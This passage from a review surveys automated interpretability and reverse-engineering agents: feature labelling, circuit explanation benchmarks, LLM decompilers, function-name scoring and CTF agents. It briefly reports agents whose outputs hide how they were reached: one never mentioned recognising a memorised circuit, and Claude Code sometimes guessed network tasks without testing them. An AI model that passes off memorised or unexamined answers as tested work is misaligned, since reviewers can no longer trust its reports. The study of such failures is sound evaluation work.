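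The explaining part starts with one or more hypotheses. For each, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not, and runs them through the model. The hypothesis is then scored on seven measures, including how well it separates the two groups of prompts and how coherent another language model judges it to be. The agent looks at the weakest scores, proposes revisions and repeats the process, typically for up to five rounds.

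For example, the single-pass label for one feature in Google's Gemma 2 was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent found that the feature's activations were mainly caused by informal French, which the label didn't mention. Its best revised label described informal French in discussions of technical problems. That label had an average rank of 1.92 among five candidates across the measures, compared with 4.07 for the original.

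For another feature, the labels "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" scored almost equally well, so the agent marked it as having several meanings. This is more useful to a reader than confidently giving the feature one label that covers only half of its activations.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also counted how often a refined hypothesis ranked above the single-pass one from the same language model. It did so for 63.5% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

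These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because one single-pass hypothesis competed with up to four refined ones. With five equally good hypotheses, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's rate is almost exactly 80%, Claude's is slightly higher but comes from a small sample, and GPT-4o mini's is lower. The agent also revised its hypotheses after seeing their scores on the same measures used to rank them. The French example suggests that refinement can correct a serious omission, but the win rates do not show that it usually improves a label.

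### Pitfalls in comparing agents with published findings

Researchers could instead check an agent against components that people have already explained. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried this with circuits, which are groups of network components that work together on one task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

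One well-known circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads in the circuit detect that John appears twice, others suppress his name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the end.

The researchers collected six circuit analyses from earlier papers and gave the components to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent could see which words a head attended to and which next word the model favoured at an intermediate layer. It could also use activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures how the model's prediction changes. In each round the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component.

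As a baseline, the same model explained each component in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results. GPT-5 compared both systems' explanations with the published ones. The agent and the single-pass system performed about equally well, but neither consistently agreed with the human analyses.

This could mean that choosing experiments added nothing. Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the comparison itself.

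The published answers may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier paper labelled one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 other text examples, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent that described this head accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

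The language model may also have memorised the answer. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in the IOI circuit by layer and number and describe what each one did. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the task. The agent never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so a reader of the results would not have noticed. For other circuits, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

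To see how much the systems relied on evidence, the researchers gradually replaced the experimental results with noise:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The systems receive the real data at α = 0 and only shuffled data at α = 1. Both systems' accuracy changed little at lower values of α but fell substantially above 0.7, so memory cannot account for all of their performance. The stability at lower values is harder to interpret, because Claude could have filled the gaps from memory or still recognised the pattern through the noise.

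Comparing final answers also leaves out how the system reached them. The agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentences, such as ones about companies instead of people, which the single-pass system could not do. The agent got no credit for these tests if both systems produced the same description.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's predictions. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The researchers exchange each set separately and define the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

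dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares the model's next-word predictions before and after the exchange.

The silhouette score uses these distances to measure how well a system has grouped the heads by function. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) / max(a, b). The score approaches 1 when groups are compact and well separated, and it is negative when heads are closer to another group than to their own.

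| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems grouped heads better than chance but usually worse than the human researchers, and neither system was clearly better. The score covers only the grouping. Two heads can belong together even when their group's label is wrong, so the score could not replace a check of the wording. The researchers present the score as a proof of concept.

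More specialised tools do not automatically help either. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, interpretability agents have not seen clear gains from current activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal activity.

### Agents as circuit explainers

Memorised answers are less of a problem if the circuits are new to the agent. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark from 84 small networks with 163 components in their circuits. Other researchers had created the networks from short programs and then trained them further so that their weights looked more natural. Each component's correct role is known because it corresponds to a variable in the program. Khan and colleagues left out the IOI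 networks to avoid memorised answers.

The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests that hypothesis by intervening in the network. If the test contradicts the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to three per component.

One network computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE found that one component's output differed in size between "x" and other letters, and proposed that the component detects "x". To test this, it planned to swap the component's activations between the two kinds of letter. If the hypothesis was right, the network should then treat an "x" as another letter and another letter as an "x".

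The researchers ran HyVE with four language models and scored whether it chose the right role from five categories, how well it described each component, and whether it identified the whole network's task.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
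| Correct task description | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Correct task description without the testing stage | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |
| Quality of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common category would score 44%, and the category results are well above that. The descriptions are less impressive, with even the best average only 0.59 on a scale where a partly correct description counts as 0.5. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the researchers used the lower grade. On a sample of 17 components, the grades agreed substantially with those of human judges.

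The fourth row compares the same language model with and without tests, a comparison missing from MAIA's evaluation against MILAN. Testing improved the task descriptions by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. The benefit therefore depends on how well the agent can carry out its tests.

The table also shows that GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code did not run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans were more likely to miss part of the hypothesis. For example, in a network that detects spam words, an agent proposed that a component combined information from earlier words to find spam patterns. Its test switched off one neuron and checked whether performance dropped, which could not show whether the component combined that information.

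If HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation. A label from a testing agent can therefore be a hypothesis that the agent failed to confirm. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to human reviewers.

General-purpose agents may skip the tests altogether. For 31 of the networks, the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the same information as HyVE but without the fixed stages. Claude Code identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same language model, but it intervened in only 15 of the networks. It relied on observation for 12, and for the other 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct task description is therefore poor evidence that an agent has examined the components.

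The researchers also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained language model. Human annotators judged eight of Claude's ten component descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had described the small networks' tasks best, got only one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a component as a cause of the answer when the component's activity only correlated with the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result shows that a good benchmark score on small networks may not carry over to a naturally trained one.

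### AnyBottle: running MAIA after selecting concepts

Testing every component takes a lot of computation, and a sparse autoencoder can contain thousands of features. Stammer and colleagues avoid most of that computation by deciding which features matter before naming any.

AnyBottle builds a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that predicts from a set of concepts that people can inspect. It starts with an ordinary classifier, which acts as a teacher, and 8,192 unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, it finds the images on which the bottleneck model's predictions differ most from the teacher's. It then examines the image regions that the teacher uses and the bottleneck model does not, and adds the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference.

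On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, this left an average of 34 concepts. Running MAIA on the full set of 8,192 would be impractical, but running it on a few dozen is feasible. The number varies with the task, and a collection of skin-lesion images needed 447.

The researchers named the concepts using OpenMAIA with Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model. OpenMAIA can generate and edit images, like the original MAIA, and has up to 25 rounds before it must conclude. Its instructions are to find out whether a concept depends on shape, texture, colour, a part of an object or the background. For instance, it can remove the colour from an image and check whether the concept stays active. It must also give a confidence score and state whether it confirmed its hypothesis through experiments or had only seen exemplars.

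However, this setup resembles single-pass labelling in two ways. The agent may answer immediately if it considers the exemplars decisive. Its opening prompt also contained only a written summary of the four strongest exemplars, because the images took up too much of the model's context window. An error in that summary could affect the label before the agent had run any experiment.

One Imagenette concept was named "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activated it seemed to show a chainsaw handle. Chainsaws and petrol pumps are both Imagenette classes, so anyone relying on the name could misunderstand why the classifier had recognised a chainsaw. The concept responded consistently to mechanical parts with handles, but its name was too specific. Comparing its responses to pictures of chainsaw handles and fuel nozzles would have been an obvious test.

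Stammer and colleagues found this mistake by looking at the images, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts. They left a systematic check of the names to future work. They recommend that a person review the names before anyone uses such a classifier for important decisions.

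## What reading and testing each show about a label

One more experiment might have corrected the "fuel nozzle" label in the AnyBottle study, but most labels for network components come from annotators that run no experiments. How much an experiment adds depends on what the annotator could already see and which mistakes the experiment could have exposed.

### Four ways to arrive at an annotation

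Some annotators only read the evidence they are given, while others choose and run their own tests and can revise their hypotheses before writing a label. Both kinds annotate programs and neural networks.

| Case | What the annotator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Infers a name from decompiled code | Recognises the six-bit loop and writes `base64_decode` |
| Running code | Chooses inputs, runs the function and compares the output with its hypothesis | Passes in `Zm9v` and expects "foo" |
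| Reading exemplars | Infers a label from inputs that strongly activate a component | Sees grass in every highlighted region and writes "grass" |
| Intervening on a network | Chooses new inputs, or changes the component's activity, and measures what happens | Shows the network an empty meadow, or switches the neuron off and checks the network's answer |

An agent that runs a program once and copies the output into a comment has not tested its annotation, because no result could have led it to revise the comment. An annotator that interprets experiments somebody else selected is also reading. The single-pass system that Haklay and colleagues compared with their agent was therefore reading, even though its material included activation-patching results for ten randomly chosen alternative prompts. The agent did no better, which is evidence against the value of choosing one's own experiments in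 that setting, but not against the value of experiments, since both systems had experimental results.

Reverse-engineering agents can often test a program as well as read its code. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, sorted such agents into static ones, which never run the program, and hybrid ones, which both read and run it. They found none that only ran it. One hybrid agent, EnIGMA+, can pause a program at a chosen point, resume it, step through its instructions and send any other command to the debugger GDB. According to *Reveree* (2026), a paper on diagnosing these agents, an agent may disassemble a function, decompile it, run it under a debugger or execute a script, so the same agent can read one function and test the next.

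Reading is the usual method for networks. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling from strongly activating inputs as the common practice for language models. MAIA and its successors are exceptions.

### The argument for testing

The case for preferring tested labels has three premises and a conclusion:

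1. A label predicts how a function or component will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. A test can show that this prediction is false.
3. Reading exemplars seldom can, because the annotator wrote the label to fit those exemplars.
4. A label that has survived a test therefore deserves more trust than one that has only been read off exemplars.

For example, testing a component on an image of an empty meadow could show that the label "grass near animals" is wrong, if the component still responds strongly. The exemplars that led the annotator to the label could show this only if the annotator had misread them.

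### Neuron 62: "sideboard" and "buffet"

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues describe a label that fitted its exemplars but failed on new images. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and labelled the 64 neurons in one of its last layers.

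Their annotator was a logic program rather than a language model, but it used the same kind of evidence. For each neuron, it received the images that produced at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation and those that produced at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in every image. The program searched about two million concepts for one that fitted the strongly activating images and excluded the others. Each concept's score, called coverage, was the share of images it sorted correctly.

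For neuron 62, the best concept was "sideboard", with a coverage of 0.991. The researchers searched Google Images for "sideboard" and showed the network 100 of the results. The neuron activated on 21% of them, compared with 29.7% of images from searches for other labels. The program's second suggestion was also "sideboard". Its third was "buffet", and for that label the neuron activated on 83.6% of 61 new images and then on 14 of 15 that the researchers had held back.

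"Buffet" also had a coverage of 0.991, so its coverage on the original images was no reason to prefer it. Neuron 62 was not unusual, since every label scored above 0.96 for coverage but only 20 of the 50 active neurons had a first label that passed on new images. Neuron 60's label, "paper towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its 87 new images activated the neuron.

These results support the third premise, although "buffet" is a weaker success than it looks. The word can mean a sideboard or a meal laid out on tables, and a Google search for it may return many pictures of food. The neuron might respond to dishes, food or crowded tables, and the held-back images would not show which because they came from the same search.

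The reported activation threshold is also doubtful. Dalal and colleagues count an image as activating a neuron if it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, which is 8.72 for neuron 1. If 43 of the 47 held-back images reached that threshold, as they report, the average activation would be at least 8.0, but they report 4.17. The published percentages may instead count any activation above zero. If so, "buffet" still did far better than "sideboard", but the researchers showed only that the neuron was active on those images, not that it was strongly active.

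### Whether rewritten code still behaves the same

A test can refute a label only if it includes an input on which the label is wrong. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) measured how often a small set of tests lacks such an input.

They studied language models that produce clean C code from a compiled function, either by rewriting a decompiler's output or by working directly from machine instructions. The new code is a very detailed claim about what the original function does, and a computer can check it by running it. Developers of these models usually check that the code compiles and passes a few tests supplied with a benchmark. Liu and colleagues added a broader comparison:

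1. They wrapped the original function in a small program that feeds it inputs.
2. A fuzzer, a tool that varies inputs in search of unexplored paths through the code, ran the original and saved a collection of inputs.
3. They compiled the model's version and ran it on the same inputs.
4. They compared return values, changes to memory, crashes and hangs. A version matched only if it agreed with the original on every input.

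The comparison covered 3,089 functions. Of 12,133 outputs that passed all the supplied tests, 4.9% behaved differently on at least one new input. In 77% of those cases, the result changed without a crash.

The function `decode6` converts a position number into coordinates in a picture divided into vertical bands. Each band is six columns wide except the last, which takes the remaining columns. In a picture 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the two full bands hold 96 positions and the last band is four columns wide. Position 100 is four places into the last band, and the original function returns (12, 6). The rewriting model SK2Decompile used one variable for both the ordinary band width and the last band's width. When that variable became 4, the code used a width of four columns for the earlier bands too and returned (8, −2), which is outside the picture.

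SK2Decompile's version passed all ten supplied tests but matched the original on only 70 of 100 generated inputs. None of the ten tests reached the last band.

The supplied benchmarks consist mostly of short, simple functions, so Liu and colleagues also took 291 functions from libraries on GitHub:

| System | Compiled | Matched on every input | Behaved differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra alone | 75% | 74% | 1% |
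| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 28% |
| DeGPT with a Qwen model, rewriting Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% | 5% |
| Hex-Rays alone | 81% | 78% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% | 9% |
| SK2Decompile, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 41% | 32% | 9% |

LLM4Decompile increased the number of functions that compiled but reduced the number that behaved correctly. In a separate set of 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, 25 of its versions no longer crashed on the input that crashes the original. An analyst who tested one of those versions could conclude that the vulnerability did not exist.

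Liu and colleagues trace many of these errors to invented details. A model may supply a plausible field, type or function call where Ghidra leaves a visible placeholder. Among GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of the outputs with invented details behaved differently from the original, against 20% of those without them. Harder functions may lead to more invented details and also more errors of other kinds, so the invented details may not explain the whole gap.

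The matched percentages are upper limits, because the fuzzer could not try every input. Its inputs reached an average of 90% of the lines in the GitHub functions.

The method cannot check names, because renaming a variable does not change the code's behaviour. A function full of misleading names would still match on every input. To test a name, an annotator has to work out what should be true of the code if the name is accurate, and check that.

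### Reading code can also refute a label

The third premise applies to exemplars but not to decompiled code, because the code also covers untried inputs. For `decode6`, the raw output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays kept the branch for the last band and matched the original on all 100 inputs. A careful reader of that output could have found the case that ten tests missed.

The table above gives some reason to trust such reading, since when raw decompiler output compiled, it rarely behaved differently from the original. But a quarter of Ghidra's functions did not compile, so the study does not measure their accuracy.

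Obfuscation makes reading much less reliable. Radey and colleagues cite a finding that two common forms each reduced a model's decompilation success by over 70%. One breaks a function into blocks and hides the order in which they run, and the other adds branches that do nothing useful. Some programs also decrypt or download code while running, so an annotator that reads only the original file misses that code.

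Running a program can reveal what it does, but malware may use strict time limits to detect that somebody is watching it. Radey and colleagues expect these limits to be a particular problem for agents because a language model takes so long between steps. They also warn that some agents can run any command they choose, which a hostile program could exploit.

For ordinary code, a name based on a careful reading may deserve more trust than one that passed two or three easy tests. Testing adds the most when the code is hard to follow or incomplete.

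### Tests that favour the first guess

An annotator that designs its own tests can choose ones that its label is likely to pass. MAIA's developers reported this kind of confirmation bias.

A lenient pass rule has a similar effect. Dalal and colleagues accepted a label if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron, regardless of how many other images did. Neuron 43 passed as "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, because 95.5% of the images for that label activated it. But 85.0% of the images from other searches did too, so the neuron's activation is weak evidence that a central reservation is present. The researchers' later statistical comparison identified one such case, in which neuron 0's responses to "building" images did not differ significantly from its responses to the rest, although "building" had passed.

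Khan and colleagues require their agent to write down the expected result before it runs an experiment, which makes it harder to reinterpret a failure as a success. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent uses rival hypotheses and closely matched negative examples. Neither safeguard helps with an explanation that the agent never proposed.

A good label can also fail a test if the generated inputs are unlike those the program or network normally receives. Neuron 1's label was "crosswalk", and the sample pictures of crosswalks that failed to activate it were mostly computer-generated, whereas the network had learned from photographs. Those failures may have more to do with the style of the pictures than with the label.

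In a comparable case from the recompilation study, LLM4Decompile's version of `decode6` gave a wrong answer for a picture ten billion columns wide, because a multiplication exceeded the largest number the variable could hold. An analyst who wants to know what the function is for can probably ignore this difference, but it could matter a great deal to someone looking for a vulnerability.

Unusual inputs can still reveal behavior that ordinary text does not. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined "dead" features, which no text in a large dataset had activated, and found prompts that activated 576 of them. In 423 cases, the prompt was only a start-of-text marker and one other token. These short prompts proved that the features could respond, but they were poor evidence of the features' role in normal text.

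### What activates a feature and what the feature causes

The first premise doesn't specify which behaviour a label should predict. Certain inputs activate a feature, and the feature then changes the model's output. A label can be right about the inputs and omit the effect on the output, or the reverse.

In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a feature activates mainly on text about business and financial competition, but amplifying it makes the model produce more words related to war. Together, these results suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An annotator that tested the feature only by varying the input could confirm the label "business competition" many times without discovering the link to war.

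Some features are hard to label from their inputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

Some ways to find a feature's effects take little compute. One is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, to see which tokens the feature promotes. This is a form of reading, since it uses the weights and runs no experiment. Another is to intervene by amplifying the feature and recording which tokens become more likely.

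Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from these methods with labels from exemplars. They gave a language model three sets of generated text, one produced while the labelled feature was amplified and two produced while other features were amplified. The model had to pick the set that matched the label, and guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features in Gemma 2, it chose correctly 49.2% of the time with exemplar labels and 56.5% with labels from the scoring matrix. Exemplar labels were usually better for predicting which inputs would activate a feature, and combining the sources generally worked best for both tasks.

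The researchers also read the two kinds of label side by side for 100 features whose labels had passed both evaluations. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For another 46%, they complemented each other or one was a broader version of the other. For the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation, so a catalogue that printed only one label for such a feature would leave out a different one that had also passed.

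A label should therefore state whether it describes what activates the feature or what amplifying the feature does. Someone searching for text about business competition needs to know what activates it, while someone who plans to change the model's behaviour by amplifying it needs to know about the war words.

Function names raise a milder version of the problem. An annotator can test the name `base64_decode` by running the function alone, because the name describes an operation. To check `decode_server_reply`, which describes what the program uses the operation for, the annotator has to look at the function's callers.

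### A dispatcher and a neuron with two labels

Some functions and components have no single role for a label to describe. This invented function is a dispatcher, which reads a command number and passes the rest of the message to one of twelve other functions:

```c
int sub_402B10(unsigned int *a1)
{
  if ( *a1 >= 12 )
    return -1;
  return off_405040[*a1](a1 + 1);
}
```

Suppose an agent tests a function that handles twelve commands, but runs it only with commands 0, 1 and 2, which open, read and delete files. The agent names the function `handle_file_command`, which fits all three results. Command 7 might record the user's keystrokes, however, and the agent would have needed to try all twelve commands to discover what the name leaves out.

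A reader can see at once that there are twelve possibilities, but not what they do, because the call goes through a table at `off_405040` and the targets are not listed in the function itself. If the table is fixed, the reader can look up each entry. If the program fills the table while running, the reader has to find the code that fills it, or an agent can stop the program in a debugger and inspect the table. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026) tests how well language models find the targets of such indirect calls. In one of its set-ups, the agent has analysis tools but is not allowed to run the program, even in an emulator.

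The best name is probably `dispatch_command`, with a comment listing the twelve targets. Reading the code shows how many roles the function has, and either reading or running it can then identify each one.

Neuron 54 in the scene network is harder to label. Its first label, "skyscraper", passed with 98.7% of new images, and its third, "hedgerow, hedge", passed with 91.2%. An annotator that stopped after the first success would have published "skyscraper" as a tested label without checking any images of hedges.

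The neuron may respond to two unrelated things, as the dog-and-cupcake neuron does. It may also respond to something that many pictures of skyscrapers and hedges share, such as open sky or repeated vertical lines. Or it may be active on most images, since about 70% of the pictures from other searches also activated it. Testing it on indoor pictures with strong vertical lines, and on outdoor pictures with no buildings or hedges, would help distinguish these explanations.

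The network has no equivalent of the dispatcher's limit of twelve, so an annotator can't tell how many more concepts would pass. Until someone tests those, an accurate entry for neuron 54 would list both labels with the 70% figure.

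## How accurate machine-written names and labels are

Accuracy figures depend on what researchers count as correct. For function names, they usually compare the generated name with the one the programmer chose. Network components have no original names, so researchers test how well a label predicts the component's behaviour on new inputs.

### Scoring a function name

The strictest measure is exact match, which counts a guess as correct only if it is identical to the name the original programmer chose. This is much too harsh, because a second programmer who understood the function perfectly would usually fail. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) cites a finding that two developers who independently name the same function choose the same name only 6.9% of the time.

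A more forgiving method splits both names into word parts and counts how many they share. It uses three quantities:

- Precision is the share of the guess's parts that also appear in the author's name.
- Recall is the share of the author's parts that also appear in the guess.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

Suppose the author called the Base64 function `base64_decode`. Three wrong guesses by the exact-match standard would score as follows.

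| Guess | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decode_base64_text` | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| `base64_encode` | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| `b64_to_bytes` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two scores should be reversed, because `b64_to_bytes` describes the function correctly and `base64_encode` would mislead readers by describing the opposite operation.

Some researchers therefore score names by meaning. SymLM, a system that predicts function names, comes with CodeWordNet, which measures how close two words are in meaning, so that a guess of "compute" can earn credit when the author wrote "calculate". But "encode" and "decode" are also closely related, so this method may also give credit for confusing them. A person or a language model can instead judge whether two names mean the same thing. The judge would probably catch that confusion, but any mistakes the judge makes would affect the score.

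Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would compare the model's guess with the developer's original name, which may not be the best one. Developers often abbreviate names, and they know things about the project that the binary doesn't contain. They also write vague names such as `process_data`, which a model could improve on.

### Results on name recovery

No single figure summarises how well language models name functions. Hu and colleagues surveyed 48 papers in which applying a language model to reverse engineering was a substantial part of the work. The papers differ in their tasks, datasets, evaluation methods and ways of presenting code to the model. They also differ in how much an analyst helped the model, which makes it hard to separate the model's ability from the analyst's.

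The choice of dataset alone can greatly change a system's score. Abusabha and Hwang describe AsmDepictor as a system that translates machine instructions into descriptive names. Its developers reported an F1 of 0.715 on their own data. Won and colleagues report that it scored only 0.05 on a different set of 64-bit programs, where the newer system SymGen scored 0.351.

SymGen is a language model fine-tuned on decompiled code. Its F1 score of 0.351 means, very roughly, that a third of the word parts matched the reference names. Some of the other names were probably acceptable synonyms, but the score is far too low for an analyst to rely on the names without checking them. The sharp drop in AsmDepictor's score is a reason to be cautious about any single score, including SymGen's. One possible cause of the drop is that programs often share library code, so a model may have been trained on near-copies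 of its test functions.

Won and colleagues built their benchmark to make such comparisons fairer. They combined the programs from earlier studies, compiled them for four types of processor at four levels of optimisation, and removed duplicate and trivial functions. This left 29.94 million lines of decompiled code for 64-bit PC processors alone. The language models they tested on the benchmark had difficulty with the complex tasks.

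The benchmark also avoids a flaw that made the task too easy in some earlier research, where programs were decompiled with their debugging information and the names were hidden afterward. Debugging information also describes how a program groups its data, so the decompiler may show one structure with three fields where it would otherwise show three unrelated variables. A model tested on this output is given evidence that an analyst with a stripped program would not have.

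Won and colleagues instead decompile the stripped program and use the unstripped copy only as an answer key. The key lists a variable name and type for each byte of a function's temporary storage. If a four-byte number called `count` occupies bytes 0 to 3, the key records `count` for each of those bytes. The researchers can then look up the correct name and type for a variable in the stripped version even if the decompiler has divided the storage differently.

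### What makes a function harder to name

Optimisation makes naming harder because it changes what a function contains. If the compiler copies `base64_decode` into the function that receives network messages, the decoder no longer exists as a separate function. Its loop becomes the most recognisable part of the combined code, and a model may name the whole function after the loop.

Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured how optimisation affects the related task of recovering complete source code. They tested language-model systems on 45,000 samples for nine types of processor, compiled at five optimisation levels. The systems performed worse on aggressively optimised code, while removing the symbols, which include the names an annotator has to replace, mainly made the recovered code less readable.

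Their results also suggest where analysts should expect more mistakes than the usual benchmarks indicate. The systems did worse on the compact instruction set common in small embedded devices than on standard ones, and much worse on languages other than C. They could also produce a function that compiled by itself but had the wrong parameters or return type. Counting successful compilations does not catch these errors, and in an analysis database a wrong parameter type can distort the code of every caller.

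Scores for heavily optimised programs may still be too high. Koller and Schmidt could reliably match far fewer functions with their source as optimisation increased. If the functions they could still match are the ones the compiler changed least, a benchmark at a high optimisation level tests the model on an easier set of functions than an analyst would face.

Abusabha and Hwang describe tools that, before naming anything, try to recognise the body of a library function inside a larger one and restore the original call. They also describe SymLM, which names a function using context from the functions that call it and those it calls. This context helps when a function's own instructions reveal little, although in a stripped program the names of neighbouring functions may also be guesses.

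Very short functions often need that context. Here is an invented example:

```c
int sub_402F00(int a1)
{
  return *(int *)(a1 + 8);
}
```

A short function that returns a number stored 8 bytes into a structure could be `get_width`, `get_user_id` or `get_error_code`, and the code doesn't show which. Long functions may do several jobs, so the annotator has to choose which one the name should describe. A benchmark's average score therefore depends partly on its mix of short and long functions.

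Obfuscation is probably worse than either. Radey and colleagues cite a drop in success at decompilation, which involves rebuilding code rather than choosing names. But a model that can't follow a function's logic has little to base a name on except surviving text strings and imports.

### How often agents identify an algorithm

An agent that can run tools might do better than a model that sees one function. *Reveree* (September 2026) tested agents based on nine Claude and GPT models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges. Each challenge contains a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and finding it usually requires some understanding of the program.

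With the standard prompt, the models solved between 44.7% and 62.4% of the challenges. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it solved only about four more challenges than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had only one attempt per challenge. The difficulty of the challenges mattered more than the choice between those two models. Opus 4.7 solved 92.6% of the 27 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for students, and 48.3% of the harder ones from the NYU-CTF collection.

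Solve rates don't measure annotation accuracy, because an agent can find a flag without understanding the program. But the researchers also recorded which analysis steps each agent completed, including whether it named the algorithm, for example as Base64.

| Step completed | picoCTF, solved | picoCTF, unsolved | NYU-CTF, solved | NYU-CTF, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed the program's structure by disassembling or decompiling | 6% | 36% | 64% | 82% |
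| Recognised the main algorithm | 77% | 95% | 76% | 46% |
| Named the algorithm | 41% | 69% | 44% | 21% |
| Worked out what a correct input must satisfy | 59% | 80% | 49% | 19% |

On the harder challenges, agents that failed had usually decompiled the program but not understood the part that mattered. On picoCTF, agents that succeeded had often skipped most of the analysis. In both collections, fewer than half of the successful runs named the algorithm, so an agent can complete its task without leaving a useful description of how the program works. The remaining runs did not necessarily name the algorithm wrongly, and some challenges may use a custom algorithm with no standard name.

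A language model judged whether an agent had recognised or named the algorithm. It was given a short description of the intended solution, but not whether the agent had found the flag, and had to quote evidence from the session. One author independently labelled 15 sessions and agreed with the model on naming in 13. Across all steps they disagreed seven times, and the model was stricter in six of those cases, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table.

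More resources rarely turned a failure into a success. When the spending limit was raised from $3 to $5 per challenge, Opus 4.7 solved 14% of the challenges it had failed. Larger models and more reasoning time did not reliably help either. *Reveree* attributes this to the limits of the models' competence, and says the next generation of models will make its rankings obsolete.

To check for memorised answers, the researchers asked three models for the flags without giving them the programs. Opus 4.7 reproduced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). None of the models reproduced a complete NYU-CTF flag.

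*Reveree* also changed the titles of challenges that a model had already solved and ran the model on them again. On NYU-CTF, Opus 4.7 then failed 7.7% of them and GPT-5 failed 30%. *Reveree* interprets such failures as a sign that models rely partly on surface cues. Some of the failures could be due to chance, however, because an agent may fail a challenge it solved before even if nothing has changed. Repeating the original challenges would have shown how often that happens.

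### Two ways to score a label

Researchers score labels for network components by checking predictions. One method, which OpenAI's researchers used, has a language model or a person predict activation strengths from the label. The score is usually the Pearson correlation with the real activations:

r = average of (a − mean of a)(p − mean of p) / (σₐ σₚ)

Here, a is the real activation on an input, p is the predicted activation, and σₐ and σₚ are their standard deviations. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

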